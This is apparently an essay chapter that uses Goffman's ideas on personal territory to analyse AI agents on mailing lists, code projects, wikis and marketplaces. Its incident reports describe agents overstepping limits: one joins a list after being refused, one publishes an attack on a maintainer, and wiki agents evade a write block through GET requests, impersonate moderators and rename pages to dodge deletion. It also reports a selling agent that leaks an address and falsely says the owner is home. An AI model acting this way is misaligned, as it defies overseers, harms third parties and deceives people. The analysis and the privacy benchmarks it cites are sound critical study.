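Fatigue limits how long a person can keep intruding on someone else. A man who wants a lower price for a second-hand bicycle may write to the seller three times before he gives up for the night, but an agent acting for him can make a slightly different offer every hour until morning. The seller has to defend her territory herself, and she will tire first. Effort also used to show how much a request mattered. A stranger who crosses a large room to ask a question shows that he cares about the answer, but an agent's tenth message is little evidence of this. An agent could also use its stamina considerately, by reading ten years of a forum's archive before it troubled anybody, which few newcomers have ever done.

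Looking away means something different for an agent that can store what it reads. Véliz (2022), in *Self-Presentation and Privacy Online*, describes Goffman's inattention as a set of norms against staring at people, following them around or photographing them. A passer-by on the pavement can satisfy all of these by looking away, because that ends the observation and most of what they saw soon fades from memory. An agent that reads a forum gives no glance that anyone could notice. It can keep every post, and its operator can search them all years later or match them with posts from elsewhere.

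An argument from Véliz gives good reason to think that people on a forum can be wronged without being disturbed. She imagines spies who bug a woman's house and record her online activity, only because they suspect the cousin she lives with. They don't interfere with how she presents herself to anybody, and they plan to tell no one what they learn about her, but she has plainly lost privacy. Véliz concludes that privacy and control over one's self-presentation are separate things, though each often supports the other. For an agent, the equivalent of lowering one's eyes would therefore have to include limiting what information it keeps, as well as behaving discreetly in the thread.

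Embarrassment is harder to replace, because it serves a purpose in Goffman's account. In "Embarrassment and Social Organization", reprinted in *Interaction Ritual*, he argued that a flustered person is still behaving in an orderly way. By blushing and stumbling, he shows that his failure bothers him and that he may do better next time. In the book's introduction, Goffman asks how little must be built into an actor for orderly interaction to emerge when he is placed among others. His essay on face suggests that the answer includes pride, tact and feelings about how one appears. An AI agent can write a convincing apology, but as far as anyone knows, it has no such feelings.

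This may not matter much online, where embarrassment is already a weak check. Véliz points out that a speaker in a room can see horrified faces and stop, while somebody who types and clicks "send" gets no such warning. She adds that most people around us offline care either about us or about their own standing in a small community, while the millions of strangers who might see a post may care about neither. She cites a study of more than 500,000 comments on about 1,600 German online petitions, in which commenters who used their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. If fear of looking bad in public restrained people much, one would expect the anonymous commenters to be more aggressive.

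Agents lack the lasting memory of a rebuke that even a thick-skinned person usually has. Ferrarotti and colleagues explain that interaction changes the behaviour of present language-model agents only within the active context, meaning the text that the model is working from at that moment. The underlying model stays the same. When somebody deploys it in another place, the adjustment may vanish unless the context goes with it. The regulars could rebuke one copy effectively and then, an hour later, meet another that makes the same mistake. Developers can give agents a memory, but they have to decide to store the rebuke and pass it on to the other copies.

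### One polite question, asked 5,000 times

Suppose a volunteer maintains a free program and answers questions about it on a public forum. An AI agent has read the manual but still cannot tell whether the program will run on its principal's old computer. It asks her politely, gives the details she needs and thanks her. She spends two minutes on the reply, and nobody could reasonably complain.

Now suppose that 5,000 agents, each working for a different person, ask her the same thing in the same week. Each agent has behaved properly, but at two minutes per reply, answering them all would take her about 167 of the week's 168 hours.

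A norm that applies to one act at a time permits all 5,000 questions, because no single question causes the harm. Better manners would not help either. If each agent added an apology that took ten seconds to read, she would spend nearly 14 more hours reading apologies.

Five thousand people could do the same to her, and something like it does happen to people who suddenly become famous. Usually it doesn't, because the asker has to find the forum, write the question, wait, and risk looking foolish in front of the regulars. Most people with an old computer try a friend first or give up. Their restraint was partly laziness and shyness, though it looked like consideration for the volunteer. A norm such as "feel free to ask" was safe while these limited the number of questions, and people could follow it without knowing that.

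Some everyday norms forbid acts that are harmless alone but harmful when many people do them. One person who walks across a lawn does no damage, yet people accept a rule against it because they can picture the path that 500 walkers would wear. The rule works partly because each walker can see the wear left by earlier ones, whereas an agent asking a single question online may have no way to detect that it is one of 5,000 agents doing so.

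The remedy depends on who is behind the agents. If one company had sent all 5,000, Goffman's terms would work well enough. The company would be a single counter-claimant taking far more than its share of a volunteer's attention, and its obvious duty would be to ask once and share the answer among its agents. But when the agents have 5,000 separate principals, no single principal has produced the total demand. Ferrarotti and colleagues warn that responsibility for harm becomes harder to trace as it spreads across connected agents, and here the agents aren't even connected.

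If a duty to search the forum first led 95 per cent of the agents to an earlier answer, the 5,000 questions would fall to 250, and she could deal with them in a little over eight hours. But the duty would do almost nothing if all 5,000 agents asked within the same few minutes, before there was an answer to find. If the 5,000 questions were spread evenly over a year, she would get about 14 a day, which would take her 27 minutes. The timing therefore matters at least as much as the wording of the duty, and no single agent controls when the others ask. Either someone who can see all the questions has to set a limit, or the agents need a way to learn how many others are asking.

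Groups of agents can also go wrong in ways that inspecting each agent would miss. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Ashery and others in which a population of agents developed a collective bias through interaction, even when the individual agents had none. The volunteer's case differs because the agents need never interact, but it poses a similar difficulty for a norm. Even if every agent passes a test, the group may not behave acceptably.

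In a passage that Brighenti and Pavoni quote, Goffman says that without quick informal repairs, public life would become "hopelessly clogged" with minor territorial offences and their adjudication. His solution assumes that offences come at a rate people can handle, as when someone bumps into a stranger and says sorry. He also noticed that institutions can take over some of the watchfulness that people would otherwise need, through warning labels, fenced roofs and building codes. An hourly cap on the number of questions a forum accepts is a similar measure. It protects the forum's volunteers without requiring askers to be considerate, or even to know that the volunteers exist.

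### Robots that do have bodies

If online agents lacked only a body, robots should fit into public places fairly well. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in a major European airport. They selected forty episodes and transcribed 22 short clips in detail. They chose clips that showed distinctive kinds of interaction and did not set out to grade the robots, so the study does not show how often things went wrong.

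In one clip, a robot meets a couple and a mother with a child who are crossing a hall. It stops in the middle of their path, though it would have been out of their way if it had carried on, and they stop too. For a few seconds nobody knows whether it is giving way or stuck. When the passengers start to walk round it, the robot sets off again into the new path of the mother and child, and the mother has to pull the child almost into a run to get past.

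The two walkers beside the scaffolding avoided this because each could read the other's course and adjust to it. A person who halts in front of someone is normally letting them through. The robot's halt did not mean that, and Brown and colleagues call the resulting confusion the "halting problem", a term from earlier work on self-driving cars. Although the robot has a body, it lacks a reliable form of what Goffman calls body gloss.

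In another clip, three people are queuing at a café. The robot heads for the gap between the first and the second, and they move apart to let it through. It stops and wiggles, its steering wheel spinning one way and then the other, and finally goes round the far side of the queue, where the third person has to step out of its way. Outside a busy toilet, a robot comes between waiting passengers and their bags, then stops in front of the door. Its sensors presumably registered only people-shaped obstacles with some floor between them, while anyone else could see that the gap at the café belonged to the people queuing.

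The robots mostly avoided collisions, each delay was short, and the cleaning staff considered them a success. Brown and colleagues think this standard is too low. They argue that people in public spaces cope well with disruption, but small frustrations accumulate, and many robots could block ordinary activity where a few are only an inconvenience. This is the volunteer's problem in a physical space, although Brown and colleagues predicted it and did not measure it. They also found that the staff had taken on new work, such as supervising the machines. When passengers from a newly arrived plane surrounded one robot at a gate, the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away by hand.

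The study shows that having a body is not enough to make an agent respect people's territory. Passengers could see these robots, walk round them and stare at them, and staff could take over the controls, yet the robots still drove into a queue. The study cannot show that a body is unnecessary, because every agent in it had one. Brown and colleagues suggest that embodiment matters beyond the risk of injury, because it gives people experiences that help them understand each other. People understand a traveller who hovers over a suitcase because they have guarded their own. The robot never needs the toilet, so it has no such experience to draw on when it meets people waiting for one.

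Like the floor cleaner, an online agent has never waited for a toilet or an answer. But unlike the floor cleaner, it runs on a model that has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who have. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is enough to make it behave well. The airport passengers also had an advantage over the volunteer, because they had only one robot to deal with and could see it coming from across the hall.

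## How should an agent enter, read and speak in a forum or mailing list?

An agent should ask before joining a forum or mailing list, and stay out if refused. It should read for its task without profiling the people who post, and speak only on terms they accept. These duties are inferences from Goffman's account. In 2026, agents broke all of them, on a scholars' mailing list, in a volunteer software project and on an almost deserted wiki.

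### An agent joins a list that had refused it

AIR-L is the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers. About 7,500 people subscribe to it for calls for papers, job advertisements and debates, and anyone can read its archive. Kettemann adds in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür* that ethics committees around the world consult the association's guidelines on online research.

In early September 2026, the association told an AI agent named Velvet Vale that it was not welcome on the list. The agent subscribed anyway through the automated sign-up and read the list for weeks without posting. Subscribers have to use their real names, and the administrators sometimes ask for a CV, according to *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The agent somehow got past both requirements.

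On 15 October, Velvet Vale (2026) introduced itself to everyone on the list in *Introduction*, describing itself as an AI identity that could form opinions and compose messages "without a human scripting every sentence". It claimed neither consciousness nor academic credentials. It asked whether an openly identified AI could take a meaningful part in an intellectual community, and it promised to stop posting if it was unwelcome. It said it had told the list's owner that it was an AI, but it did not report the owner's answer.

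Ten minutes later, in the first reply, Julian Hopkins, a learning technologist at Glasgow, wrote that whoever had created the agent should be the one to introduce it and explain the research, so that subscribers could make an informed choice. Eight minutes after that, Alex Hanna wrote that she did not consent to "an 'AI agent' ingesting the messages on this list". The association removed the agent within hours. Over the next two days researchers sent more than 100 replies. Most were hostile or worried, though Kettemann found that almost a third also reflected on the community itself.

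One subscriber emailed the agent to ask who ran it, and it named Kevin Quinn. On 17 October Quinn, who lives in Oklahoma and has no academic background, wrote to some of the subscribers himself, and the association asked him to stop. He told an interviewer that he had made Velvet Vale for company, knew little about its emails and had not directly told it to defy the administrators. The association's president still held him responsible because he had created the agent and ran it.

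### What the agent trespassed on

The association's claim to choose its members is the clearest one in this case. Access to a list is not among Goffman's eight territories, but it resembles a stall, which a person holds completely or not at all, and the right of people in conversation to keep others from joining. Anyone could get past the sign-up page, just as anyone could move a coat left to hold a library chair, but the association's refusal still applied after someone did.

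Kettemann identifies the same offence. In his view, the agent did nothing wrong by wanting to join, but it ignored a refusal and then made a show of respecting the community's right to decide. The list had a written rule about real names, and the association had turned this agent down individually, so the offence can't be blamed on an unwritten norm that a newcomer might miss.

The agent may have lost its record of the refusal, and Quinn was apparently not reading its mail. But Velvet Vale had enough of a record to mention its enquiry six weeks later.

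A written ban can fail even when it appears on the sign-up page. stux (2026), who runs a server on the social network Mastodon, complained that agents were ignoring a rule against them and replaced it with a charge of €100 per account and €10 per email. At least one agent seems to have held back from signing up where such forms were in place. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a message from an agent that said it had come across sign-up forms and applied to none of them. It wrote that pretending the sign-up question was meant for it would be "the exact behaviour the question exists to catch". AIR-L's administrators would have welcomed that restraint, though the only evidence for it is the agent's own word, in an unsolicited email to Schneier.

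Velvet Vale's introduction was a milder intrusion on the conversational preserve. People who join a mailing list have agreed to hear from strangers, newcomers often introduce themselves, and the agent's question was reasonable to ask researchers who study the internet. But if each of the 7,500 subscribers gave the message ten seconds, it still used up nearly 21 hours of human attention, while sending it took the agent almost no effort.

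Quinn's emails arguably intruded more, even though Hopkins had asked the person responsible to come forward. Subscribers had opened themselves to messages sent through the list, but not to private mail from anyone who could find their addresses.

It is harder to say whether the agent violated their information preserve. One woman left the list because she didn't want to be experimented on without knowing it and worried that someone would store her old emails and use them for another purpose. Yet Velvet Vale could have read the same discussions in the public archive without subscribing. Kettemann replies that public access to a conversation has never meant consent to every use of it.

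### Why nobody protested about the crawlers

Programs have been reading the AIR-L mailing list for a long time. Bots can crawl its archive at any time, and developers can train language models on the collected text. Kettemann notes that nobody had asked the subscribers about this and that none of them had complained. Yet they objected strongly to an agent that greeted them politely.

His explanation is the uncanny valley, an idea the Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. A machine seems more familiar the more it resembles a person, until the resemblance is very close but imperfect, and then familiarity turns into unease. People can tolerate a crawler because it is invisible infrastructure. Velvet Vale had a name, a research question and good academic manners, so it resembled a colleague closely enough to be disturbing.

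Goffman's 1979 essay "Footing" suggests a different explanation. It distinguishes the ratified participants in a conversation from bystanders, who may overhear it without belonging to it. A crawler is at most a bystander, because it copies people's messages but asks nothing of them. Velvet Vale claimed the standing of a participant, who has a right to address everyone and expect an answer, but only the other participants could grant that standing.

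To compare the explanations, suppose the association had refused a human marketing consultant, and he had signed up anyway, read for several weeks and then asked whether he might join in. There would be nothing uncanny about him, but subscribers would probably still object and the administrators would probably still remove him. 凤凰网 compares the episode to a meeting at which people discover a stranger sitting behind them, who cheerfully announces that he has been listening for weeks. The comparison works just as well if the stranger is human. But researchers probably would not write more than 100 messages about a marketing consultant. The uncanny valley may therefore explain the length of the discussion better than it explains the wish to remove the agent.

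The earliest replies also fit Goffman's account better. Hopkins wanted to know who was responsible, and Hanna objected to the ingestion of messages, but neither called the agent eerie. They were probably not reacting to the ignored refusal either, because subscribers seem to have learned of it only when the administrators removed the account.

Neither explanation fits Hanna's objection well, since it applies equally to a crawler. Crawlers may have escaped objection simply because they do not announce themselves, whereas Velvet Vale's introduction gave people something to answer. If so, Velvet Vale lost its place partly because it was open, while the silent programs went on reading. Kettemann acknowledges that a community that shuts out open agents may end up rewarding hidden ones. A list that prefers open agents needs to give their operators a reason to choose openness, such as an application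 procedure that approves some agents.

Kettemann is willing to discuss conditions under which agents could participate in a scholarly community. He does not assume that such a community's boundaries are fair, since scholars long excluded women, indigenous communities and laypeople from the production of knowledge. But those people could have answered for what they knew if scholars had let them, whereas he thinks an agent cannot. He would therefore draw the line between accountable and unaccountable participation rather than between humans and AI.

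A person could be accountable for what an agent posts. In April 2026, in a thread on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list to which Karp (2026) also contributed, Adrian Gropper argued that it was unfair to restrict his tools if he took full responsibility for what he posted. He thought the real problem was that nobody could enforce human responsibility. NumPy's *AI Policy* is stricter. It asks contributors to NumPy, a numerical library for Python, not to let AI speak for them in discussions, except to translate or correct grammar, and remarks that the developers can talk to a chatbot themselves if they want to. Their objection would apply even if Gropper took responsibility for everything he posted, because they want discussions to be with another person.

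### Reading without staring

Civil inattention, Goffman's rule for looking at strangers, is relevant to Hanna's worry about ingestion, which concerns reading. In *The ethics of inattention*, Sharon and Koops argue that civil inattention protects people's privacy in public. Passengers on a tram could study a woman's face or read the letter in her hand, and she has some privacy because they don't. Hardly anyone notices this protection because it consists of things people don't do. Sharon and Koops want it to play a larger part in policy debates.

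New technology can disable civil inattention, and Sharon and Koops's main example is facial recognition. If a passenger's glasses can match a woman's face to her name, he can learn more from a glance than he once could from a long stare, and still look polite. Even a passenger who means well has trouble being inattentive if his device identifies everybody automatically. Sharon and Koops think their analysis gives some support to banning facial recognition, but they suggest that people could also develop new practices of inattention in the meantime.

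Mailing lists have offered a similar protection. Suppose a doctoral student asked a naive question on a list fifteen years ago. Thousands of people could see the question, and it is still in the archive, but nearly everyone who read it has forgotten it and few would bother to look it up. An agent that has stored the archive can connect the question to her name in seconds, whenever somebody asks about her.

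People post because they want others to read them, so an agent can show restraint without reading as little as possible. How much it reads matters less than whether it is reading about a subject or a person. An agent that goes through forty posts to find out why a program crashes is behaving like a conscientious newcomer, but it is staring if it goes through forty posts by one woman to learn where she works and what annoys her, even though she made them all public.

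An agent can limit what it remembers partly by deleting some of what it reads. It could keep the solution to a crash but delete its copies of the posts, and it could avoid matching authors with their accounts elsewhere. On a scholarly list, researchers expect credit for their ideas, so the agent would have to keep the name with each idea and delete the rest. It should also remember some things for longer than a person might, above all that a community has told it to stay away.

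Subscribers to a list cannot tell whether an agent has deleted a file, so they would have to rely on someone's promise that it has. Kettemann argues that a promise presupposes someone who can keep it. For Velvet Vale that person was Quinn, who said he hardly knew what the agent was sending.

### A task kept for beginners

An agent that read closely about one person caused the best-known incident of early 2026. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for Python. In February, an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the OpenClaw agent software, submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was for human contributors. The agent then researched him and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. It answered the closure by posting a link to the attack, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who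 wrote about the incident that week.

The agent had chosen a task labelled "good first issue". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the possible improvement himself and had spent longer describing and measuring it than the change would have taken. He did this so that a new programmer could learn on something small but real, with the maintainers' help. In Goffman's terms, he was giving up his turn as a favour, like the woman with the full trolley who waves the next customer ahead, and the agent took the place he was holding for a newcomer.

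Matplotlib's general policy put part of this obligation in writing by requiring a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on volunteers. The purpose of the "good first issue" label was easier to miss, because an agent that takes it literally will read it as an invitation. The *Policy on generative AI* for silx, another scientific library, makes this purpose explicit. It forbids AI on issues tagged as easy, on the grounds that their value lies in a human learning by doing.

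One reader told Shambaugh that he could have avoided the quarrel by judging the code and ignoring who had sent it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have rejected it anyway. But they had offered the task so that a beginner could learn from it, and a beginner would have learned something from their explanation even if they rejected the code.

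The attack was a much worse offence than the submission. A maintainer has the right to refuse a contribution, and the agent tried to punish Shambaugh for using it. It searched for information about him and published what it found, along with some invented details, where any stranger could read it. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly when people had followed a link straight to its blog. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

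It is uncertain whether a person ordered the attack. The agent's operator came forward anonymously, denied ordering it, and described the agent as a social experiment that ran with very little supervision. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. In a later post, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that an operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had posed as an agent.

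The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming god and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. It gave priority, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", to a rule that covered the attack well enough: "Don't be an asshole". But that rule is only a few words long, and an agent that mistakes a refusal for bullying may not recognise that its own attack breaks the rule.

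After Wikipedia's editors banned an agent, it made a similar complaint in several blog posts, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. People often complain about moderators' decisions, and doing so does not trespass on anyone in the way that a dossier on the moderator does. The agent edited at about the pace of a human, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how editors disagreed over whether the existing ban on "bot-like editing" covered it. Some thought it did, while others pointed out that they had worried about older bots because of their speed and volume.

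### A wiki that looked abandoned

It was not obvious at first that DSE Wiki, a German-language site about programming, still had any users whom agents could offend. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that the site was some 25 years old and had received about ten edits in the previous two decades. On 11 May 2026 agents began to fill it with pages. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) report finding about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on web-research tasks, some with time limits, and used the wiki to pass one another answers. When the findings were published on 4 September, OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own.

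Anyone could edit the site, as Fortune (2026) notes in comparing it to Wikipedia. An open page that nobody has touched for years resembles the abandoned cars that Sacks's police unit towed away. A few notes on such a page would have been a small liberty. Using thousands of pages was obtrusion in Goffman's sense, because the agents claimed far more of a shared place than any visitor could expect.

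The administrator then began deleting the pages, which should have settled the question of ownership. For five days the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The administrator was working in alphabetical order, so agents gave some new pages names beginning with "ZZZ" so that they would be deleted last. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links, and Von Arx and colleagues found that they impersonated the site's moderators. This went further than the AIR-L case, in which a single agent ignored one refusal, because these agents studied how the refusals worked and planned around them.

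The agents' developers had restricted this conduct by blocking the agents from writing to the internet. The agents got around the block with GET requests, which browsers normally send only to fetch a page. The developers presumably set the block so that the agents would solve the tasks separately. Any protection it gave the owners of small websites was accidental, and those owners could not have known that they depended on it.

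*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers soon found agents on other sites. Some of these agents left traces just by reading. In a second article, Fortune (2026) reports that they requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. The requests contained the agents' queries and one user's access key, which all ended up in a log that anyone could see.

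The same article mentions a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher built, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to leave one another links. That is a small number, and the teacher might well have allowed the edits if the agents had asked.

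## What does an agent owe the people it deals with in marketplaces and private messages?

An agent in a marketplace usually has some kind of invitation, because its principal has given it an account and the other party to the deal has agreed to hear from strangers. It owes both of them honesty and care with the information they share, and it owes other customers a fair chance at the goods. In late September 2026, an agent called Muse failed a seller and a buyer on the same evening, over a second-hand keyboard.

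### "Yep, I'm here!"

Meta launched Muse on 8 September as a personal agent with its own web browser and payment card. It asks before sending an email or spending money, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. One listing was for a small Logitech keyboard at 15 Canadian dollars.

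Markus Brinsa gives the fullest account of the day on his blog, Chatbots Behaving Badly, though much of what is known comes from Robb and his screenshots. Robb gave Muse his address as the pickup location and told it to keep its messages "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, Robb chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". He took this to mean that Muse could answer messages without checking each one with him, but he expected to hear from it before it accepted an offer.

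A man named Usman offered ten dollars. Muse accepted and sent him the street address. He reached the building at about 9:15 that evening with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was there, and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 Robb's account answered, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was not at home and did not know anybody was coming. Usman kept writing, gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Robb heard about all this from Muse late that night, after Muse had already apologised to Usman from Robb's account.

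David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that Meta's checks of similar reports had always found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission properly. Robb answered that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already outside. On 28 September, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was too early to say whether Muse had overstepped a permission or used one that Robb had given it. Three weeks later, Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Robb and the buyer had made amends and that Meta had been in touch with Robb about what went wrong. According to Brinsa, Muse did ask for permission, but the request was so broad that Robb did not realise what he was agreeing to. Robb has since said that the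 settings were partly to blame and that the prompt was easy to overlook.

### What Robb lost and what Usman lost

Muse trespassed on three of Robb's territories. His address belonged to his information preserve. The keyboard was part of his possessional territory, and so was the decision to sell it for ten dollars, because a claim in Goffman's sense includes the right to dispose of a thing. His home was a fixed territory, and Muse invited a stranger to it at night. Robb's building has security, which made the visit less dangerous than it might have been. He might have accepted the ten dollars if Muse had asked, but like the woman with the full trolley in the grocery, he never got the chance to make the concession himself.

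Goffman's terms fit the leaked address awkwardly. Usman was hardly a counter-claimant, since he only asked where to collect something he had bought. Robb's own agent should have been defending his claim but was instead the impediment to it.

Usman lost an evening trip and 23 minutes outside the building. None of Goffman's eight territories directly covers a person's time. The closest is the turn, because Muse put him next in line for the keyboard when it accepted his offer, then kept him waiting. He waited 11 of the 23 minutes after Muse falsely told him that Robb was there. That message intruded on nobody's territory, but it was probably the worst thing Muse did to him. False signals of this kind would break down the cooperation between pedestrians that Goffman describes.

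Muse may have written it simply because most sellers who have just given out their address are at home, and an agent told to sound casual and human could easily produce the reply such a seller would give. A person would have known whether the reply was true. Usman had no idea that he was writing to software, so he could not allow for the possibility that the sender didn't know.

If Robb had approved the price and the address beforehand, he would have had little to complain about. But his approval could not have made it acceptable to tell Usman that Robb was at home when he wasn't. Asking the principal for approval before each sensitive step therefore protects only the principal. Muse owed it to Usman not to claim anything it couldn't know, and preferably to tell him that it couldn't say whether anyone was in, in which case he might have gone home at 9:27.

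### Who controls an address, and where it may go

On Goffman's account, the leak was wrong because Robb did not control it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers another way to judge it, which she calls contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that people should gather and share information only in ways that suit its context and follow that context's norms of distribution. A patient tells her doctor about an illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist, but neither expects the news to reach her employer. Nissenbaum (2007) counts contexts, roles and informational norms among the theory's key elements. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which proposes a privacy defence for AI agents, applies the theory by describing any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, its type and its "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which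 the information is shared.

In the keyboard sale, the sender was Muse writing as Robb, the recipient was Usman, the person concerned was Robb, and the information was Robb's home address. The terms are harder to identify. People selling second-hand goods probably give their address only to a buyer who has agreed on a price and a time. The message to Usman was fairly ordinary by that norm, since he had agreed to buy the keyboard and was coming to collect it. But Robb wrote that Muse had told "people" his address. If Muse was sending it to anyone who made an offer, most of those messages broke the norm.

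The two analyses also treat the click on "Allow Always" differently. If what matters is Robb's control, the click's significance depends largely on what he meant by it. When he asked, Muse explained that it had taken the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies together as permission to share the address, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence about the cause, but any defence of Muse would have to make a similar argument. Under contextual integrity the click matters less, because a hasty choice in a settings box does not change what sellers normally tell strangers. Robb also had not given up his interest in the address by typing it into Muse. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticises the theory but credits it with explaining how someone can tell a trusted third party something and still have a privacy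 interest in it.

Contextual integrity is also easier for an agent to apply when it cannot ask the person concerned. Suppose Robb shared his flat with a sister who was hiding from a former partner. The address would be hers too, and Muse could get Robb's consent but not hers. A norm against giving the address to casual bidders would protect her without anyone having to know she was there.

Its weakness is that it relies on norms people already follow, and hardly any exist yet for what an agent may tell a buyer. If enough agents put the seller's address in their first reply, buyers would come to expect it. Custom alone would then give no grounds for objecting, but a seller who wanted to keep her address private would still have a complaint in Goffman's terms. Agents may be especially prone to this kind of drift. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found in experiments that agents become more likely to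 disclose sensitive details when they see other agents do so.

An agent could reasonably use both ideas in turn, first ruling out whatever the setting's norms forbid, then asking its principal about anything that is permitted but hard to undo, such as telling a stranger where the principal lives.

### How often agents pass on what they should not

Computer scientists have tested agents against contextual integrity rather than against Goffman. The largest recent test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 agents 936 errands across eleven applications, including Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and a calendar. In one errand, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email telling an engineering manager where each job candidate stands. The files the agent must read also include a note that one candidate disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour in a background check. The manager is entitled to the hiring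 status but not to the note, yet an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put the note in the email.

To decide what counted as private, the researchers had a language model judge each item in the role of three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one relaxed. They kept an item only when all three objected to the disclosure, and they checked it against privacy laws. They did not show these limits to the agents. They also reworded the errands to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for an email that the manager could use without looking anything up. They never asked for the private item itself.

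The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, leaked at least one protected item in 32.5 per cent of the errands. The worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software, did so in 94.4 per cent. When the researchers ran every errand five times, the best agent leaked at least once in 46 per cent of the errands, so an agent that keeps a secret on one run may leak it on another. Opus 5's single-run rate was higher, at 43.6 per cent, when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code, so the surrounding software matters as well as the model. All 12 agents completed more than 93 per cent of the errands, so the leaks did not come from a general lack of skill.

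These figures are not estimates of everyday leakage, because Guo and colleagues kept only errands on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between kinds of information are more instructive. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of credit-card details and 29.4 per cent of US social security numbers, but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. They were better at protecting information that looks secret in any context than information whose sensitivity depends on who receives it. A hotel booking, for example, is harmless for the hotel to see but can be revealing if sent to an employer, and much the same is true of a home address. People also find such cases harder to judge. A person who checked a sample disagreed with a few of the labels, and thought that hotel staff might reasonably be told some of a guest's preferences.

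A smaller test points the same way. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, put 15 agents through 117 scenarios in a simulated set of personal apps. In one, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. The agents leaked in 67.9 per cent of scenarios on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that tempt agents to overshare, and they advise using the rates only to compare agents. Rates varied widely even among capable agents. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 per cent of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 per cent, though both usually included what the recipient needed. Three light interventions cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points on the runs where agents attempted the task and also made their work more useful, so a good part of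 the problem looks fixable.

An agent often needs private information to do its job, so withholding that information is often not a workable remedy. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. It needs to know how low the stock is and how much the company will pay, but a supplier who learned either could charge more. In the paper's design, separate software therefore checks each draft message against rules about what the recipient may learn. Such a check could have held back Robb's address until he approved it, but it would have let "Yep, I'm here!" through because it contained nothing private.

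### Other people's messages

The people who write to an agent's principal have territories too. Someone who confides in a friend by private message has not agreed to let the friend's software read the message, and she may not know that the software exists. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that, according to internal Meta posts, Muse had accessed encrypted personal messages and sent users chats that seemed to belong to other people. The app had been downloaded more than 10 million times by then, and its users correspond with people who never chose it.

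Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. A user who regrets connecting her inbox can disconnect it, but that does little for the friend whose messages the agent has read. In practice, the agent's duty is to open only the conversations its task requires. If a user wants to know when her sister's train arrives, the agent should not read the rest of the family's messages.

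Group chats are harder than private ones because a remark has to suit everyone who will see it. *PrivacyFlow* cites work by Ruzzetti and colleagues, who found that assistants acting for one user leak substantially more in group conversations. Before mentioning a colleague's illness at a dinner, a person usually checks who is at the table. The equivalent for an agent is reading the list of members before it writes.

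### Getting there first

A cheap bicycle on a second-hand site normally goes to whoever writes first, and an agent that checks the site every few seconds will nearly always be first. The agent hasn't jumped a queue, since nobody was in line before it, but "first come, first served" favors wealthier people once being first can be bought. Sellers can correct for this without finding out who used an agent. A seller could collect offers until eight in the evening and then choose one or draw lots. In an auction, bidders could each enter a maximum once and let the site raise their bids up to it, so that an agent gains little by bidding all night.

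Agents can also claim more than they mean to use. Suppose a user asks for dinner somewhere nice on Friday, and her agent books three restaurants so that she can decide later. Until it cancels two of them, it is taking up tables as the man on the train took up seats. People do this too, but each booking takes them some effort, and a student saving chairs in a library has only one coat to leave. An agent can reserve a hundred tables as easily as one, so it should hold no more than its principal can use and release the rest as soon as she has chosen.

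The closest equivalent to Goffman's use space in an online shop is the website's capacity. If 1,000 people want a sold-out pair of shoes and each checks the page twice a day, the shop receives 2,000 requests a day. If each instead sends an agent that checks every ten seconds, it receives 8.64 million, and a small shop's site may slow down for customers who want something else. An agent can leave capacity for those customers by checking only as often as its task requires, or by signing up for the shop's own alert.

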